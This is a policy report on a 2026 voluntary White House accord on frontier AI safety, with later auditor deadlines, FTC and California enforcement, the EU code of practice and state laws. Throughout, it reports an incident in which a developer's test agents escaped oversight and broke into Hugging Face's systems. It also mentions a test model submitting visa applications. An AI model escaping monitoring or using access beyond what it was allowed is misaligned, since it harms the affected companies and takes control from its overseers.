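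The industry was also publicly debating whether to slow down. Duball notes that several developers at the meeting had joined calls to pace frontier development, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been the most vocal. The accord addresses the break-ins, but none of its commitments involves slowing development.

On the day of the meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. One test of the accord is whether it would have made those concerns harder to ignore.

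### What the companies promised

The text fits on one page, and the signatures are on a second. It has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The first comes from an order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI.

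Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
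2. **A team that checks the controls.** Staff confirm that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It hears from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies already handle their accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. For companies listed in the United States, however, the law requires most of this and a public body oversees the auditors.

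The fourth layer is probably the most useful, because it gives worried staff a route to directors who do not run the company. At OpenAI, a warning about rushed tests could have reached directors with less stake in the schedule, but the internal team would have had to pass it on and the directors would have had to be willing to delay the work. The accord calls on companies to fix problems but does not require them to stop training or hold back a release in the meantime. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a company's risk thresholds was firmer.

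The first layer covers monitoring "during training and deployment" but does not mention testing, when the break-ins happened. The clause about hacking is not limited to any stage, so a reasonable reader would apply it to testing too. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

None of the four layers involves publishing anything. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on major new models, and that was one of the promises they kept best.

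### What "morally binding" means

The accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", created no new regulatory requirement, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and that it was "very hard" to have an outsider "get into these models" because they were so complex. His remarks are in tension with the third commitment, which calls for outsiders to do roughly that.

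A company that breaks its word therefore risks its reputation and the goodwill of the president, who signed the accord alongside its chief executive. That goodwill matters because the same administration had cut off two of Anthropic's models in June and could find other ways to create difficulties for a developer that embarrassed it.

The accord's sentence about future laws adds little pressure. It states that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time" but sets no date or trigger for a bill, and the companies commit to the steps either way. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete, and called consensus "elusive". Companies therefore had little reason to expect Congress to punish them for refusing to comply.

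The signatories and the administration disagreed on whether more should follow. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done, according to Basu.

### The task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to advance the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group is meant to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

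The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also has a leading role, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Five days earlier, Trump had left the commission out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. The commission had its own inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, so one of the officials asking companies to keep a voluntary promise also led an agency that could issue subpoenas.

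A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and this prompted the task force's first "action", according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. By 16 October the task force was telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord had not asked for this, and its four layers send reports to a company's own directors. If developers comply, the government will also hear about incidents.

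The 120-day clock in Stan's headline would run out in mid-February 2027 if it started when the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body had the backing of a strong regulator, which the chemical industry's lacked. The task force could fill that role only if developers believed it would act against a company that failed an inspection.

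### The December dates

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of Musk's xAI, and the White House published the dates reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company is to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
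| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether anyone outside will learn the result |

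The last item is worded less firmly than the others. The signatories "committed to" having the standards in place, but each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company must hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, so an auditor who starts in December may have nothing to audit against. The auditor could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. The board committees aim to meet by the day the standards are due, so a committee could confirm at that meeting that standards exist, but would have had little time to see whether they work.

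The wording also became vaguer between September and December. In September the companies promised an independent assessment of whether their controls work. In December they agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company could arguably satisfy the second version by paying an outside group to test one model. Even if that test revealed a good deal about the model, it might show very little about whether the company's staff would notice an agent escaping from a test.

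*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the year-end plans should cover cybersecurity and biological risks, and that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. It also points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls must monitor, and that companies face no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

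#### What the signatories already had

The companies agreed to these dates on 3 December, but that doesn't show that any of them will meet the deadlines. The White House wording that Reuters quoted did not name an auditor. Some signatories may have taken the required steps before the meeting without announcing them.

Several companies already had similar arrangements. Google had used outside groups to test its Gemini models, and SecureBio had tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI. Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. These arrangements don't fully match the September text, because the outside groups examined models rather than the company's controls, and the trust sits outside Anthropic's board. But a company could easily extend an existing contract and describe it as the new audit. To show that the accord changed anything, the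 company would have to explain what the auditor now examines that no outsider examined before.

### Developers outside the accord

Microsoft and Amazon are the most obvious companies missing from the accord. Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft had agreed to government testing in May 2026. It is unclear why neither signed the accord, or whether the White House asked them to. Both have belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which the task force chose as its channel to the signatories, so that channel includes companies with no duties under the accord.

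No Chinese developer signed the accord either. When Trump announced it, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The accord therefore doesn't address a common reason for weakening safety promises, which is the fear that a careful American company will fall behind a less careful Chinese one.

Nvidia's presence is less significant than it looks, because controls on frontier models would cost it relatively little. The company trains some models but earns most of its money selling chips to the other signatories.

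### The arguments over self-policing

Speed is part of the administration's case. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, and few legislatures could write and pass a law on frontier models in that time. By comparison, the companies at Seoul had almost nine months to publish a safety framework.

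The accord also makes each company responsible for its own technology, and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A chief executive who signed it in person will find it harder to blame a later failure on a junior team. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg argued that companies need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. That need gives them a commercial reason to take the audits seriously, but only if customers can see the results.

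Companies can also revise voluntary controls quickly. A law passed in 2025 might have required tests that late-2026 models would pass easily or that no longer measured anything important. And an accord among six American companies does not have to wait for a treaty with China, which could take years or never come. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that other questions remained unanswered.

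Critics reply that the companies choose the controls, write the minimum standards, hire the auditor and decide what to publish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the most detailed version of this objection. She points out that the accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality.

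Suppose one company hires a firm that did not help design its safeguards, gives the firm access to internal logs and lets it choose what to examine. Another company hires the consultants who built its safeguards and asks them to check only the protections against biological misuse. Both have an outside auditor by 31 December, and both can announce a favourable report. A customer who reads the two announcements may not realise that the second auditor never checked whether the company's agents could break out of a test.

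Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, published methods and independent checks on the quality of their work. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from such rules, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. The chemical industry's experience supports her case, since outside certification there had no discernible effect on emissions.

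An auditor's access matters as much as its qualifications. Senator Blumenthal had already raised reports that OpenAI restricted an independent audit of the Hugging Face breach. Nothing in the four layers would clearly prevent a company from restricting its new auditor in the same way.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further. He told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. "Only" is too strong, since companies have fixed flaws that government testers found under voluntary agreements. But he is right that the accord doesn't change the race. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little, but delaying a model because of the auditor's findings could cost it a great deal, and the accord gives it hardly any new reason to accept that cost.

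The critics have the stronger argument about the audits, and the supporters have the stronger one about speed. Which argument matters more depends largely on whether the companies spend the next few months writing demanding standards or just meeting the deadlines.

### What would count as success by February 2027

If the companies disclose their progress, outsiders could check thirty facts in early February, one for each of the five commitments at each of the six companies. To meet the schedule, each company would at a minimum have named its auditor, published its roadmap, adopted written standards and confirmed that its board committee had met. A company that had done none of this would plainly have missed the dates, so the December schedule is easier to check than most promises developers have made at summits.

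Meeting all thirty would show compliance but not necessarily safer conduct. Better evidence would be an auditor's contract that guaranteed access to internal records and the right to report unfavourable findings, and a public summary of what the audit covered and left out. The most convincing evidence would be a company making a costly change it had previously resisted, such as postponing a test or a release because the auditor or the board committee objected. Few audits are likely to get that far by February, so the lack of such a case by then would be only weak evidence against the accord.

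Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, offer a rough comparison. If they also hire outside auditors and set up board reviews this winter, the signatories might well have done so without the accord. If only the signatories do, the accord looks more important, although two companies are too few to settle the question.

The number of reported break-ins would be a poor measure over so short a period. It could easily rise because better monitoring catches incidents that companies used to miss, and because the task force is asking them to report more. A fall could mean that the controls worked or that companies had stopped looking. An auditor with access to the logs could tell which, but outsiders will find out only if the company lets the auditor publish the finding.

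## Voluntary promises that acquired legal force

Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Other voluntary promises have acquired legal consequences. Authorities can treat a false safety claim as consumer deception, the European Union has tied a voluntary code to legal duties, and American states have turned some of the companies' own practices into law.

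### Safety claims as deceptive statements

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people bought or did. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

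The FTC has enforced voluntary promises in this way before. Few American businesses had a general legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but the agency could act against a company that broke its own published policy. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. The order made the penalty possible, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

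Many AI safety promises are too vague for the FTC to prove that a company broke them. In 2023 companies told the White House that they would prioritise research on societal risks, and a developer could defend that claim by pointing to almost any research team. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing resources for safety was more specific, but the FTC would first have to establish which teams' work counted. A claim that staff watch every test is much easier to disprove, because the FTC could check it against the company's own records.

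Promises about severe risks are also harder to enforce under consumer law because a misleading claim must be material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. A parent may well choose a chatbot because its maker says it is safe for children, but it is less clear that customers choose one because of how the developer guards its unreleased models. Consumer law therefore works best for claims about the product on sale, whereas the Seoul promises mostly concerned dangers to the wider public.

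#### The FTC inquiry

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each was more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

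Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Curi thought the demands appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning to investors that the government would probably continue to scrutinise it disproportionately, but they are weak evidence of this because other companies received demands too.

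The FTC has not found that either company broke the law, and the inquiry could end without a case, but it could still influence them in the meantime. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, which is more than companies usually say about a critical letter from a legislator.

#### California's case against OpenAI

California has gone further than the FTC. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

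If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, that claim is specific enough for records to disprove. But the state has only made allegations, and a court will have to decide what OpenAI said and whether it was misleading.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be trivial or enormous depending on whether the court counts one violation or one for every Californian who used ChatGPT. The state also argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance. That claim does not depend on any promise, so the state could win part of the case even if the court finds that nobody was misled.

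### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

The Act gives little detail on how to do this. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts after consulting companies and others, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework much like the one companies had promised at Seoul, but must also send it to the EU's AI Office, along with reports on each new model and on serious incidents.

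A company may refuse to sign, but it must then show that it meets the same legal duties in some other way. The Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more certainty about what would count as compliance.

| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security | Bound by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Yes |
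| xAI | Refused | Refused | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Refused | Refused | Yes |

The table shows the companies' positions in August 2025. xAI said the code's other requirements would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

These choices have produced no clear difference in the companies' public conduct. Meta had published a safety framework five months before it rejected the code. xAI finished its framework within weeks of signing the safety chapter, so the code may have sped up the work, but the final version was weaker than the draft in several places. Anthropic signed the whole code and, seven months later, still dropped its promise to pause. The companies may differ more in what they send to the AI Office, most of which is not public.

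The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Just before that date, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The timing suggests that the new powers prompted OpenAI to explain its safety work, but not that OpenAI changed its safeguards.

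On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office now expected companies to have signed the code or prepared another way to comply, and it asked those with the most advanced models extra questions. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal problems that companies leave out of their own reports.

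The enforcement reported so far consists of questions rather than fines. The office may also struggle to check the answers, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In the earlier compliance model, Europe has made S very large, but q depends on whether a small team can spot a misleading answer.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

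California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* traces those duties to the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened.

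| Subject | Voluntary practice | What SB 53 added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Companies promised at Seoul to publish one | A duty to publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Changes to the framework | Companies promised to explain them | A 30-day deadline for publishing a material change and the reasons |
| New models | Companies promised the White House to publish reports | A duty to publish a report by the time of release |
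| Serious incidents | Companies chose what to disclose | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Staff who raise concerns | Some companies had their own policies | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous channel at large developers |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The National Law Review gives the reporting deadlines and notes that the attorney general enforces the penalties. A $1 million fine is tiny for a company the size of Anthropic, so the embarrassment of an official finding is probably the stronger deterrent.

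SB 53 did not set a standard that a framework must meet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, described the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A vague plan is easier to comply with than a precise one, which gives developers a reason to remove firm wording. They can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the law's reach. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document.

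#### Two early tests

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that its framework required for a model with a "High" cyber rating. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

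Before SB 53, this would have been a dispute about whether OpenAI had kept its word. The law gave an official the power to settle it, but OpenAI had still written the commitment itself, and there has been no public ruling.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a larger gap in SB 53. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. For loss of control over a model, the law requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

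The first page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law but not SB 53. In its biggest case against a frontier developer, the state has so far relied mainly on general laws much older than the technology.

#### New York

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

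New York still went further in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new state office will oversee them, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*.

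### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

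These attempts matter even if they fail, because a developer has to guess both whether a state law will pass and whether it will survive. In the example at the start of this report, the developer took a safety test because it thought there was a 30% chance it would be forced to, and it would have refused if the chance were below 20%. If it also believes the federal government has an even chance of blocking the law, the 30% falls to 15% and it refuses. A federal law that replaced the state rules with equally strict ones would not have this effect, but by autumn 2026 Congress had agreed on neither a federal standard nor a ban on state rules.

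### Do promises lead to law or delay it?

The main evidence that voluntary promises make later laws easier to pass is the content of those laws. Companies had been writing safety frameworks since 2023, and by the end of 2025 the EU code and SB 53 both called for such documents. Legislators could borrow an idea that companies had already tried, and companies found it hard to argue that they could not comply. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalise what leading developers already did.

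Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the process to continue. They argue that SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better laws later. This depends on the evidence reaching the state, and the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported to it.

However, Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, three months before companies made their promises at the Seoul summit. California's legislature passed it that August, but Newsom vetoed it. This history fits CSIS's finding that, across the states, modest bills that mirror industry practice pass and demanding ones fail. Voluntary practice may have made a law easier to pass by lowering what the law required.

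Lobbying provides the clearest evidence for delay. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. If he had agreed, a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI could have replaced duties under state law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

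Voluntary promises may also have delayed federal law. The Biden administration called the 2023 commitments a first step towards binding rules, but Congress passed none, and Trump presented the 2026 accord as a reason to let companies police themselves. Britain also said it would legislate but has relied on voluntary testing instead. Neither case shows that voluntary promises caused the delay, since Congress struggles to pass any technology law and Britain may have feared driving developers away. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, an early promise can weaken the push for a law, but nobody has measured this effect for AI.

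The companies' positions have also changed for reasons unrelated to their promises. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI would have had to take such precautions anyway, and a law would make its rivals take them too.

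Newsom moved in the same direction the next month, ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He was responding to alarm over the break-ins, which had done more to revive those proposals than two years of voluntary commitments.
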